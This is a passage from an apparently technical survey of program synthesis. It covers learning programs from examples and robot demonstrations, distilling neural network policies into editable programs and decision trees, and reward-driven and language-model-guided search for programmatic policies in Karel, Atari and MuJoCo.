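All these remedies need at least one program that fits the examples. When the search runs out of time, an ordinary synthesiser returns nothing, so the user can only guess which example to change. Zhang and colleagues built an interface that shows what the search has tried. A line chart tracks how many examples each attempted pattern satisfies. A second view lists representative patterns, including those that come closest to satisfying all the examples. A third arranges the attempts as a tree, with a branch for each way of starting a pattern. The user can tell the synthesiser to try a branch first or never to try it again.

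Eighteen students each tried one task with this interface and another with an ordinary synthesiser, spending up to 20 minutes on each. Eleven succeeded with the interface and five without it (p = 0.09). Nearly everyone solved the easy task with either tool. On the two hard tasks, 5 of 12 attempts succeeded with the interface and none of 12 without it (p = 0.04). This result is encouraging, but the researchers analysed the hard tasks separately only after the overall difference had fallen short of significance, so the study needs repeating with more people.

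Thirteen students preferred the tree, five the lists of patterns, and none the line chart. The tree lets the user cut off a useless branch, whereas the line chart can show that the search is going badly but gives the user no way to correct it.

Three students came close to the right pattern and then ran out of time. One was writing a pattern for the months 01 to 12 and had reached one that accepted 10 and 11 but not 12. He only had to add a 2 to a list of allowed digits, but the interface didn't let him type it in, so he could only steer the synthesiser towards it. Seven of the 18 said they wanted to enter part of a program themselves. But all of them already knew some regular expressions, and a person who didn't might not recognise a pattern that was nearly right.

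### Learning from demonstrations

A robot's demonstration is a longer kind of example. It records a series of situations and what the robot, or the person controlling it, did in each one. Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2020), in *Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis*, used such records to learn programs for soccer robots. Their method, LDIPS, produced this one, put here into plain words:

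```
if already kicking, or (distance to ball < 150 and speed relative to ball < 100): kick
else if the ball's speed > 100: intercept the ball
else: go to the ball
```

A person supplied the outline of this program and left four blanks. LDIPS filled in the three numbers and chose "the ball's speed" as the quantity to test in the second line. It can also produce the outline itself by collecting every change of action in the demonstrations and writing a rule for each.

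To fit a threshold, LDIPS separates the moments when the robot changed to a given action from the moments when it did something else. Suppose the robot started to kick at distances of 90 and 140, and did not kick at 160 or 300. The constraint solver looks for a number t for which "distance < t" is true at 90 and 140 and false at 160 and 300. Any t above 140 and up to 160 works. If the robot had also started to kick at 200, no t would work, because the rule would have to be true at 200 and false at 160. LDIPS would then try a different quantity or a more complicated condition.

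The demonstrations do not show where between 140 and 160 the threshold belongs. Someone who knows the robot's kicking range could choose better than the solver.

LDIPS enumerates candidate quantities and merges those that give the same values throughout the demonstrations. It also tracks physical units, so it never adds a distance to a speed. For the attacking robot, these two measures reduced the number of candidate quantities from 14,184 to 175, and the search did not finish without them.

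An attacker program learned from ten demonstration runs, containing 750 examples, scored in 87 percent of simulated attempts. A neural network trained on about 778,000 examples scored in 78 percent, and one trained on the same 750 examples scored in 25 percent. The comparison favours the programs because the demonstrations came from attackers that experts had written as programs of much the same kind, which scored in 89 percent of attempts. A program that fitted the data exactly was therefore likely to exist, and the examples had none of the inconsistencies that a person using a joystick would introduce. A single mistaken kick at 200 would leave the solver with no threshold that fits all the examples.

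The soccer program decides what to do from one moment to the next, but household tasks also need loops. *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks (Extended Version)* (Patton, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hotel worker who wants a robot to collect dirty sheets. The worker demonstrates the task once, in two rooms. The first room has one dirty sheet and one clean one, and the second has two dirty ones. In each room, the worker opens the laundry bin, puts in the dirty sheets one at a time and closes the bin. The whole demonstration takes 12 actions.

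The PROLEX system replaces individual objects with their types, so that "grab sheet 1" and "grab sheet 3" both become "grab a sheet". It then looks for a regular expression that describes the whole sequence. Repeated parts of the expression become loops in the program, and optional parts become "if" statements. This produces an outline with blanks for the objects and conditions.

Some outlines cannot work however PROLEX fills them in. Without a condition, the robot would pick up all four sheets, but the demonstration contains only three grabs. PROLEX can rule out every program with that outline at once. With the right outline, it has to find a condition that is true of the three sheets in the bin and false of the one left behind. A language model suggests which properties to try first. It ranks cleanliness above colour, for example, because cleanliness has more to do with laundry. The finished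 program reads roughly like this:

```
for each room:
    go there, find a bin and open it
    for each bed, and for each sheet:
        if the sheet is dirty and lies on that bed: put it in the bin
    close the bin
```

Patton and colleagues tested PROLEX on 120 problems, made up of 40 tasks in three simulated environments. For 80 percent of the problems, it found within two minutes a program that fitted the single demonstration. Of those programs, 81 percent matched the intended one, or about 65 percent of all the problems. A version of PROLEX that didn't find the outline first solved nothing. CVC5, a leading constraint-based synthesiser, found programs for only 25 percent of the tasks in the easiest environment, even when the researchers gave it the correct outline. PROLEX found programs for 88 percent of those tasks without being given the outline.

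When PROLEX found a program that fitted but was wrong, the demonstration had usually left something out. If every sheet had been dirty, the worker would have put them all in the bin, and a program without a condition would have fitted. If there had been only one bed, a program without a loop would have fitted. The programs it found were more often right in cluttered environments, where fewer wrong programs happen to touch exactly the right objects. A demonstration in a tidy test room may therefore produce a worse program than one in a messy room.

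These demonstrations were also unusually clean, because the researchers wrote the correct program for each task and ran it to produce the demonstration. A real hotel worker might pick up a pillow by mistake, and a system that requires an exact match would then search for a program that picks up the pillow too.

### Learned libraries and language models

Search by size works best when the right program is short, and the length of a program depends on the available primitives. DreamCoder, a system from 2021, solves a set of problems, looks for fragments that recur in the solutions, and adds the useful ones to the language as new primitives. It also trains a neural network to predict which primitives a new problem will need.

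Adding a new primitive can make the search much smaller. With ten primitives, there are a million sequences of six. If a new primitive replaces a three-piece fragment, a program that took six pieces now takes four, and there are only 11⁴ = 14,641 sequences to try. The benefit to a reader is less certain, because the program is shorter but someone has to find out what the new primitive does and give it a sensible name.

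Language models have changed the search more radically, since they can write Python instead of a DSL. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, found that models of the time did poorly when given only examples, but improved greatly with further training on similar problems. Their trained model found a correct program for 82 percent of a difficult set of text-editing tasks, compared with 33 percent for Flash Fill in Excel. The model could also use general knowledge. When a user's examples turned "NY" into "New York" and "CA" into "California", it wrote a program with a table of state names, which Gulwani's language cannot supply.

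The model almost never got a program right on the first attempt, so Li and Ellis kept the old method of proposing programs and checking them. They had the model write tens or hundreds of programs and discarded any that failed an example. The model also did worse on unfamiliar problems. A smaller version solved 76 percent of the text-editing tasks after training on similar ones, but 59 percent after training on a collection of simpler tasks.

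Older methods were still competitive in 2025. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis: No Clear Winners* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with genetic programming, which changes programs at random and keeps the better ones. Models have improved so much since then that the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

Users can now also explain in words what their examples leave open. Li and Ellis deliberately gave their model no description of the task, but an ordinary user has no reason to leave one out. The instruction "Put the family name first, even if it has two words" would settle how to rearrange Le Guin's name, provided that the model can identify her family name.

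When the user does not think to say this, the model still has to choose a program. Chan and Cotterell used a language model to supply the prior and found that its poor calibration limited their method's accuracy: the probabilities it gives to programs do not match how often those programs are right. Gulwani's preferences were crude, but anyone could read and reorder them, whereas a language model's preferences are in its weights, so the user cannot see why it chose one program over the others that fitted.

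## Can a trained neural network be turned into an editable program?

People can give only a limited number of examples, but a trained neural network can supply an action for any situation, so a synthesiser can collect as many examples as it needs. *Distillation* trains a simpler model, here a program or a decision tree, to imitate the network. Researchers have distilled networks that drive cars, play Atari games and control simulated robots. Some have also tried to extract the algorithm from the network's internals, which is harder.

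### Copying the network's choices

The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, runs the network, records what it does in each situation, and fits a program to the record. Suppose the network steers a car and keeps it within half a metre of the middle of the road, so all the examples come from that narrow strip. The program steers slightly less well than the network, and after a while the car is a metre and a half from the middle. The record has no examples from there, so the program may steer the wrong way and take the car even farther from the recorded positions. A program that makes an error in 1 percent of its decisions has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of making at least one in 100 decisions, and any error could start such a drift.

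A 2011 algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", deals with this by collecting examples where the program goes:

1. Run the network and record its action in each situation.
2. Fit a program to the record.
3. Run the program and note the situations it reaches.
4. Work out what the network would have done in those situations, and add this to the record.
5. Fit a new program to the whole record and go back to step 3.

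After a set number of rounds, the researchers usually keep the program that performed best. In the driving example, step 3 puts the car a metre and a half off course, and step 4 records how the network would steer it back. This assumes the network can recover from there, which is uncertain if the car seldom left the middle of the road in training.

When Kohler and colleagues distilled their roughly 40,000 small policies, DAgger, with its extra steps, gave much better results than behaviour cloning on both classic control tasks and simulated robots.

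### Giving more weight to critical decisions

DAgger gives every disagreement with the network the same weight. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove that this can favour the worse of two programs. In a numerical version of their example, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor. The network moves it 19 steps to the left and then through a door, which earns 100 points. If the robot walks past the door, the run ends with no points. A prize at the far right of the corridor is worth 99 points.

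A program that always goes left matches 19 of the network's 20 decisions but scores 0. One that always goes right scores 99, even though it disagrees with the network at almost every step because the network would turn back.

Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives each situation a weight:

weight = value of the network's action − value of the worst action

The value of an action is the total reward expected if the robot takes it and the network makes every later decision. Five steps from the start, going the wrong way loses no reward because the robot can still turn back, so the weight is 100 − 100 = 0. At the door, the weight is 100 − 0 = 100. VIPER picks training examples in proportion to these weights, so the tree's branches go mainly to the decisions that most affect the reward. Some networks estimate these values as part of their training. For others, VIPER instead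 uses the logarithm of the probability the network gives each action.

In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (tests and final actions) that won every game 21–0. Without the weights, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. But when Kohler and colleagues repeated the comparison, trees of the same size played about equally well with and without the weights. They suggest that their network's value estimates may have been poor, or that their trees' more flexible tests made the weights less useful. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

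A tree of 769 nodes is hard to read, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that software could verify. For a simplified Pong with a wall instead of an opponent, they extracted a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. A constraint solver then found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle swung back and forth and might miss the ball. The original network did not fail in this case, so the fault came from the distillation.

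The researchers found the region where the tree chose a bad action and added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in that region. They ran the solver again, and it proved that the edited tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds. They could not do the same for the network, which may have had undetected faults of its own.

### Searching for a driving program

Fast algorithms exist for fitting decision trees to examples, but programs with formulas are harder to find. A small change to a driving program may make no difference or may crash the car, so the reward does little to guide a search. Verma and colleagues worked around this problem in their 2018 racing work by first training a network and then searching for a program that gives similar commands.

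Their search starts from a program that already imitates the network fairly well. It lists programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tunes the numbers in each. It keeps the one whose commands differ least from the network's in the recorded situations. It then drives a lap with that program, adds the new situations to the record as DAgger does, and repeats until the reward stops rising. These are the lap times in minutes and seconds on two tracks, of which Aalborg is the harder:

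| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program from the full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program with no "if" | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |
| Program found without adding situations | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

The program was 13 percent slower than the network on the easier track and 45 percent slower on the harder one. Finding a good program required both the network and the added situations. The "if" saved only 0.04 seconds on the easier track. In the acceleration program that Verma and colleagues print, the "if" slightly raises the target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, which is probably rare.

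The program also steered more smoothly. When the researchers made the two sensors the program relies on fail half the time, it drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network. The program also finished four unfamiliar tracks on which the network crashed, though the next section covers whether that result is reliable.

Distilling a finished network can fail because the network may have learned something that no short program can express. PROPEL, a 2019 method by Verma and colleagues, therefore alternates between programs and networks. It starts with a program, adds a neural network that adjusts the program's actions, and trains the network on reward. It then finds a new program that imitates the combination, and repeats the process from that program. The network is useful because training can work out which way to nudge each weight, which it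 can't do for a program's structure. Returning to a program each round keeps the result within what the language can express. Verma and colleagues also prove convergence results that allow for imperfect imitation.

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) uses a simpler method that makes small changes to a program until it imitates a trained network. At swinging a pendulum upright, its programs did almost as well as the policies they copied.

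### INTERPRETER and its edits

INTERPRETER, a 2024 system by Kohler and colleagues, produces programs meant for editing. It generated the Pong program mentioned earlier, in which they replaced the opponent's height with the ball's.

INTERPRETER first drops every input that never changes, such as the paddles' horizontal position in Pong. In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers, this cuts the inputs from 172 to 54. INTERPRETER then runs ten rounds of DAgger, or VIPER's variant of it, and fits a tree with a limited number of branches in each round.

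The tests in these trees can use the difference between two inputs. A tree can therefore check whether the paddle is above the ball with a single test of whether the paddle's height minus the ball's is above zero. A tree that can only test one height at a time has to approximate this with a series of tests, such as "the ball is below 50 and the paddle is above 50", then the same for 60, and so on. On the Atari games, no tree without difference tests performed nearly as well as the networks.

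Finally, INTERPRETER turns each test into a Python if-else statement and merges branches that lead to the same action. This step involves no learning, so the Python program makes the same decisions as the tree. The whole process takes a few minutes. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games, but they could not control two simulated walking robots.

A program that matches a network does not always play well. In their later study, Kohler and colleagues set a fixed target score for each game, and none of their small policies reached it in Seaquest. The programs also rely on separate software that reads the positions of objects from the game's memory rather than from the screen. INTERPRETER therefore replaces the network's decisions but does not recognise what is in the picture.

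Seaquest provides the clearest measured edit. The manual tells players to rescue as many divers as they can, but the reward used in training came from shooting enemies and not from each diver saved. The network learned to shoot, and the program copied it. When the researchers calculated which inputs mattered most to the program, the divers were not among them, and when they watched it play, it fought sharks and did not bring the divers it had picked up to the surface. They added one rule at the top, which says roughly:

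```
if the horizontal position of diver_0 is above zero: go up
```

The share of games in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent without retraining. This is a large effect for one line, but saving divers is exactly what the line was meant to achieve. While its condition holds, the submarine can only rise, so it neither shoots nor dodges sideways. Someone who knew the game would understand the line's aim at once, but would need to learn what "diver_0" stands for before they could write the condition.

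The Pong program scored 15.5 before the edit, and correcting its fault required changing only one input. Earlier researchers had dealt with the same fault by hiding the opponent and retraining the network.

Tennis needed a different kind of edit, because no program of up to 64 nodes could match the network. The player may be on either side of the net, and each side requires its own strategy. The researchers extracted a 32-node program for each side and wrote a one-line rule that chooses between them. Together they did better than a single 64-node program, but people first had to notice that the task could be split in two.

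### What a fidelity score can hide

*Fidelity* measures how often a program makes the same choice as the network it copies. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses the standard formula:

fidelity = situations in which both choose the same action ÷ situations tested

The program should be tested on situations that were not used to fit it. Even then, a program with 95 percent fidelity can be misleading about the network. In the corridor, the program that always goes left has 95 percent fidelity on its own route, but it is wrong on the only decision that earns anything. Disagreements also add up. If they occur at random, the program has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of matching the network on 20 decisions in a row.

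If the test situations all come from runs of the network, they don't include the places where the program goes after its first mistake. A behaviour-cloned driver could score 99 percent on situations from the middle of the road and still crash once it drifts towards the edge.

A program can reproduce every action correctly and still select them using the wrong conditions. Kohler and colleagues also used INTERPRETER to copy a human expert's rule for fertilising maize: apply 27 units of nitrogen on day 39 after planting, 35 on day 45 and 54 on day 80. The program reproduced every action, but it first checks whether "nitrogen" minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, which makes no agronomic sense.

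If "nitrogen" means the total applied so far, the total minus the day number is −18 on both day 45 (27 − 45) and day 80 (62 − 80), so one threshold happens to trigger both doses. If a farmer changes the first dose in the program from 27 to 30, the difference on day 45 is only −15, and the program waits until day 48 to give the second dose. The expert would still have given it on day 45. Neither the original rule nor the program's fidelity score of 100 percent would lead anyone to expect this side effect from editing one line. The soccer-robot method in the last section avoids this kind of formula because it never combines quantities with different units.

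Letting the tree grow can raise its fidelity but makes it harder to read. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies*, which control a team of agents, have about 1,800 tests each when limited to 15 tests in a row, and about 4,200 when limited to 20. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) instead starts with a tree extracted by Kohler and colleagues' method, cuts it back step by step, and measures the reward after each cut, so that a person can choose how much performance to give up for a shorter tree.

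Fidelity matters more when a program explains the network than when it replaces it. As an explanation, the 31-node Pong tree would have led a reader to blame the network for a fault it didn't have. In a replacement, disagreement with the network matters only when it makes the behaviour worse. Some INTERPRETER programs scored higher than their networks, and the Seaquest edit improved the program by making it disagree with its network. A team that plans to deploy a program should focus on testing the program itself, and use fidelity to help find that program.

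### Reading the algorithm inside the network

Distillation uses only the actions a network takes in different situations. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a method that also examines the network's internal workings. MIPS works on *recurrent* networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers, the *hidden state*, as a memory of earlier items.

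MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, much as one can describe the same map with the axes turned, so MIPS picks a set with many zeros and whole numbers. Next, it runs the network on many inputs and looks at the hidden states. In a network trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into just four tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two yes-or-no facts, so MIPS labelled them with two bits, tabulated how each new pair of digits changed those bits, and searched for the shortest formulas that fit the table. It found these:

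```
output = 1 if an odd number of (carry, first digit, second digit) are 1, else 0
new carry = 1 if at least two of them are 1, else 0
```

This is the column addition that children learn at school, but in binary. The network learned it from examples alone, and Michaud and colleagues then proved that the program adds any binary numbers correctly.

Hidden states can also stand for whole numbers. If they take the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can subtract 0.2, divide by 1.5 and get 1, 2, 4 and 5.

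The simplification step makes the programs much easier to read. Without it, MIPS produced a correct program for adding up the last five numbers in a list, but the program had five variables, starting values such as 198 and 483, and updates such as "−b + c + 190". With the step included, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples, but failed 13 that MIPS solved. That comparison is now out of date. MIPS failed on almost half of the tasks even though the researchers had left out every task that their networks could not learn perfectly. Some networks were too noisy for MIPS to recover an exact table. Others, such as those trained to find the most frequent number, seem to have kept a quantity on a continuous scale, so there were no clusters to label.

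### Training a network that will become a program

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restrict a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, so that it can only learn computations that translate directly into Python. This avoids the need to decipher the network after training. Each piece of information has its own named variable. An attention head can compare one variable with another by a fixed rule and copy a value from the matching position.

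In one task, the input alternates between letters and numbers, and the network has to output the number that followed a given letter the last time it appeared. One head in the resulting program copies the previous item to each position. Another finds the latest position whose previous item was that letter, and copies the number from that position.

Training cannot easily adjust all-or-nothing choices, so the network starts with weighted mixtures of several variables and rules. Training sharpens each mixture until one option remains, and a fixed procedure then writes out the Python. The program behaves exactly like the final, sharpened network, but it may behave very differently from the network before sharpening. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found a partly trained network that got 90.5 percent of additions entirely right, while the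 program they extracted from it at that point got 14.2 percent.

Lee and colleagues also found a fault in a program that had passed every test. The program counts how often each value occurs in a list, but when given seven copies of the number 4, it answered six. By reading the code, they discovered that it counted to seven correctly but had no label for the answer "seven", because none of the training examples needed it. They fixed the fault by adding examples with higher counts and retraining the whole model, not by editing the code. All five retrained models then gave the right answer for all 335,922 possible inputs in the range the researchers checked.

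Another task was to list the values in order of frequency. The programs for this task were more than 2,000 lines long, and each made its final choice by adding up learned scores. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the second answer should be 3. One program correctly counted four 4s, but that count lowered the score of the right answer by 8.6 and the score of the wrong answer by only 1.4, so the program chose the wrong answer. The researchers could trace this mistake but could not work out the program's overall method. Although a program like this is written in Python, correcting it would still mean adjusting weights.

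### How large a network can people convert?

Distillation is limited more by how complicated the behaviour is than by the size of the network, because the method only needs the network's actions. A few lines of code replaced the racing network, which had more than 700,000 weights. But VIPER needed a tree of 9,757 nodes to come close to the network that controls a simulated running robot, and the tree still scored 4 percent lower.

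Methods that read a network's internals have converted only small networks in full. MIPS's tasks required hidden states of at most 81 numbers. The transformers that Lee and colleagues trained for their main comparison had at most four layers. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from another specially restricted transformer.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts with ordinary transformers instead. Its method rewrites the whole network in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, then changes parts of the program to find which are needed. The method often recovered a short program, but the networks were small, did simple tasks, and had learned rules that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. In large language models, researchers have replaced only parts of the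 network, such as the attention heads described earlier.

In late 2026, researchers began giving networks' weights directly to language models. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tests whether a language model can understand a network by reading its weights as text, without running it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models translated a network that plays Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, into Python. The program written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choice as the network in every game state. Two other models independently found that the network ignores the bricks.

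But that network had not learned from data. Another language model had written its weights directly, setting only 4 percent of them, typically to values around 10. In a network trained in the usual way, nearly all the weights were in use, with a typical size of 0.08. The Breakout result therefore shows that a language model can recover a program that another model has written into weights. This is much easier than finding a program in a trained network, which may not contain a short one.

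## Can programs be learned from reward, and do they match neural networks?

Distillation needs a trained network to copy, but other methods learn a program from *reward* alone, meaning the score for good results on a task. Researchers call learning from reward *reinforcement learning*, and they usually do it by training a neural network with an algorithm such as PPO. On many tasks, the best programs learned from reward now score as well as networks. Programs still do worse at controlling a robot joint by joint, and the evidence that they handle unfamiliar situations better than networks is weaker than it first seemed.

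### Why reward is a poor guide

Much of this research uses Karel, a small language designed to teach beginners programming. Karel programs control a robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The robot has five actions, such as "move" and "turn left", and five observations, such as whether the way ahead is clear. Programs combine these with "if", "while" and "repeat".

Suppose the robot stands at one end of a corridor ten cells long and earns one point for reaching the other end. Here are two programs it might run:

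```
while the way ahead is clear: move
if the way ahead is clear: move
```

The first program earns the point, but the second, which has "if" in place of "while", moves one cell, stops and earns nothing. There is no intermediate step between the two words to try. Almost every other program scores zero too, so a search that reaches the second program can't use the score to detect that it is one word away from success.

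A network is easier to improve than a program because a small change to one weight changes the average reward gradually. The estimates of which way to adjust each weight are called the *gradient*, and the structure of a program doesn't have one.

### Searching for Karel programs

In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues tried to smooth out the jumps. They generated 50,000 random Karel programs and used most of them to train a network that turns a program into a list of numbers and back. The training rewarded the network for giving similar numbers to programs that behave alike. To solve a task, their system, LEAPS, picks lists of numbers at random, turns them into programs and runs them. It then picks new lists close to the average of the best ones, and repeats.

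LEAPS equalled or beat every neural network in the study on five of six tasks, but on one of those five, picking up markers around a house, it averaged only 0.18 out of 1.

Three years later, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, showed that the list of numbers was unnecessary. They used *hill climbing*, which works directly on the program:

1. Write a random program and run it.
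2. Make 250 variants, each with one randomly chosen part replaced by new random code.
3. If a variant scores higher, continue from there. If none does, start again with a new random program.

With up to a million programs per run, hill climbing got full marks on all six original tasks. On four harder ones, it did at least as well as LEAPS and two related methods. In one of these, DoorKey, the robot earns half a point for picking up a key, which opens a second room, and another half for finishing the job there. Hill climbing averaged 0.84, while LEAPS never got past 0.5, because usually no small change to a program that fetches the key raises its score.

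Carvalho and colleagues also looked into why converting programs to numbers hadn't helped LEAPS. A random change to a program altered the robot's behaviour about as much as a comparable change to the numbers did, so the conversion had not made the search much smoother. When they started climbs from 10,000 random points, climbs that changed the programs directly were never more likely to get stuck at a low score than climbs that changed the numbers, and were often much less likely to.

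Trying a million programs is easy in a simulated grid but impossible on a real robot. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, trained a transformer on the same 50,000 random programs and had it write new ones. The transformer roughly matched LEAPS after trying 28 to 63 different programs per task, whereas LEAPS had tried 295 to 30,278.

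### Starting from a language model's draft

Random programs are a poor starting point for a search when a language model can write sensible ones. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LLM-GS, a system in which GPT-4 writes the first programs and hill climbing improves them.

GPT-4 was much better at Python than at Karel. When it was asked to write Karel programs directly for one task, Snake, only 30 percent ran. When it was asked for Python that used only Karel's actions and observations, which was then converted to Karel automatically, 99 percent ran.

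LLM-GS also widens its search, starting with 32 variants per step on the assumption that the draft is nearly right and increasing to 2,048 if nothing works. The number grows by multiplication, so the midpoint of this range is 256, which is 8 times 32 and an eighth of 2,048.

On DoorKey, GPT-4's drafts had a stage for each of the two rooms, but the robot couldn't navigate reliably. The drafts scored about 0.5, the same score at which LEAPS got stuck. Hill climbing from these drafts could fix the navigation without inventing the second stage, and it reached the maximum score within about 500,000 programs. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 to revise its own programs, the scores stopped rising after about two rounds.

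Liu and colleagues say that a user without programming skills can get a working program by describing a task in words. They tested this on two new tasks, changing only the descriptions, and LLM-GS still beat ordinary hill climbing. But they wrote the descriptions themselves, and their DoorKey description includes which way the robot faces at the start, a detail a hotel worker might not think to mention.

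Language models can also make the variants. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, kept a population of ten Python programs for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. In each generation, GPT-4o rewrote or combined the better programs. With about 45 calls to the model, the best of three prompting methods succeeded in 40 percent of landing attempts, and the other two in 22 and 16 percent. The best method also told the model how the landings had failed and gave it hints about the task.

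A longer run with about 200 calls produced a 59-line program that succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a PPO network. The program has separate rules for high, middle and low altitude, and its first rule fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0.

The result is weaker evidence than the two percentages suggest. It comes from a single long run, and if the final test used ten landings, as the scoring during the search did, the difference is one landing. The program's average reward was also lower, at 144 against 214. Success means a reward of at least 200, so the successful 70 percent of landings contribute at least 0.7 × 200 = 140 to the average. The other 30 percent contribute at most 4, so the failed landings averaged at most about 13 points each, far below the threshold for success.

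### Code to Control: revising a program after each game

Ahmed and colleagues dropped random search for their Atari games and relied on revision by the language model, which had stalled for GPT-4. Their method, Code to Control, produced the Pong program from the first section. It works like this:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 receives a description of the inputs, the possible actions and the first observation, and writes a program. It gets no demonstration and no rules of the game.
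2. The program plays one game.
3. The model receives the program, a record of the game and the score, and writes a new version.
4. This repeats until the programs have played 20 games. The best-scoring version is the result.

The instructions tell the model to look at the moments just before a death, when the program probably met a case its conditions don't cover. Most of the useful revisions were small. In Space Invaders, for example, the model added a rule that estimates when an approaching bullet will hit and moves the player out of the way.

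The model always revises the latest version, even if an earlier one was better. Across 360 games, 72 percent scored below the best earlier score in the same run, and 28 percent scored more than a quarter lower than the previous game. Every version ran without crashing, so the lower scores came from working code that played worse. The best version typically appeared around the fifth game. Hill climbing never moves to a worse program, and Ahmed and colleagues get much of the same protection by saving the best one. Saving the best version is also sensible for anyone who asks a language model to improve a working program.

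On all six Atari games, the programs beat PPO networks trained for 100,000 steps, where a step is one action. Against networks trained for 20 million steps, they won on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby and lost on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps on most games. They take 11 millionths of a second to choose an action, about a seventh of the time the PPO network needs.

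These results look better than they are. Each score is the best single game of a run, so luck may have raised it. The programs also read a list of objects from separate software rather than the screen, as INTERPRETER's do, so they don't have to do the hard work of recognising a bullet. In a warehouse or a kitchen, somebody would have to build that software first.

### Keeping the program and refitting its numbers

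A program's structure may still be right when its numbers are wrong. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a falling bird through gaps between pipes by making it flap to rise. After three programs had learned on the ordinary game, they changed its physics in eight ways.

All three programs survived the full 20,000 steps under four of the changes, including stronger gravity and narrower gaps. Where a program failed, the researchers left its rules alone and used a random search to refit its numbers. This restored full survival in three of five cases and helped in the other two. It couldn't rescue the programs when gravity pulled upwards, because no choice of numbers makes the rule "flap when the bird is too low" work if the bird falls upwards. Ahmed and colleagues report only the programs' results under the altered physics, so it is unclear whether a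 network would have done as well.

Refitting by hand would be a natural job for a non-programmer, who could turn a few labelled dials without touching the rules. But not every number in a learned program is connected to anything. The printed Flappy Bird program tests the bird's vertical speed in four places. In three of them, it does nothing if the bird is falling fast, and also does nothing if it isn't:

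```
if the bird is more than 50 pixels below the middle of the gap: flap
if the bird is falling faster than 0.5: do nothing
otherwise: do nothing
```

Someone who thinks the bird falls too fast might change the 0.5 and see no difference. The program already plays well, so removing the useless line would not have raised the reward.

### Controlling motors

Atari programs choose from a handful of actions. A walking robot needs a number for every motor many times a second, and small errors can make it fall. For these tasks, Ahmed and colleagues split the work. A language model, here Claude Opus 4.8, writes a list of quantities that might matter, which they call *features*, and a random search decides how much each one counts. The command to the motors is

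action = clip(W × features)

where W is a table of weights with one row per motor, and "clip" cuts off values beyond what the motor accepts. Suppose one motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, and there are three features: body tilt, forward speed and a rhythm that rises and falls like a pendulum. If their present values are 0.5, 0.9 and −0.2 and the motor's weights are 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5, the sum is 0.40 + 1.08 − 0.10 = 1.38, so the motor gets 1.

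The search makes small random changes to all the weights, runs the robot with them, and moves the weights in the directions that earned more reward. It first puts the features on a common scale, because otherwise the same change in weight would have a far larger effect on a feature with values in the hundreds. The model writes six separate lists of features, the search fits weights to each, and the best list is kept with its weights. Unlike in the Atari games, the model gets no feedback on how its lists performed.

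These are some of the scores in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. CQL trains a neural network on recorded data, and the planner chooses its actions by trying them out in the simulator itself:

| Task | Code to Control | CQL network | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 3,959 | −1 | 893 |
| Swimmer | 321 | 28 | 318 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 67 | 43 |
| Ant | 1,004 | 998 | 1,305 |
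| Humanoid | 473 | 393 | 1,861 |
| Reacher (an arm) | −9.2 | −11.5 | −6.8 |

Code to Control beat CQL on all ten tasks and the planner on six. HalfCheetah ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps, but some other tasks mostly reward staying upright, and robots scored highly on those while barely moving.

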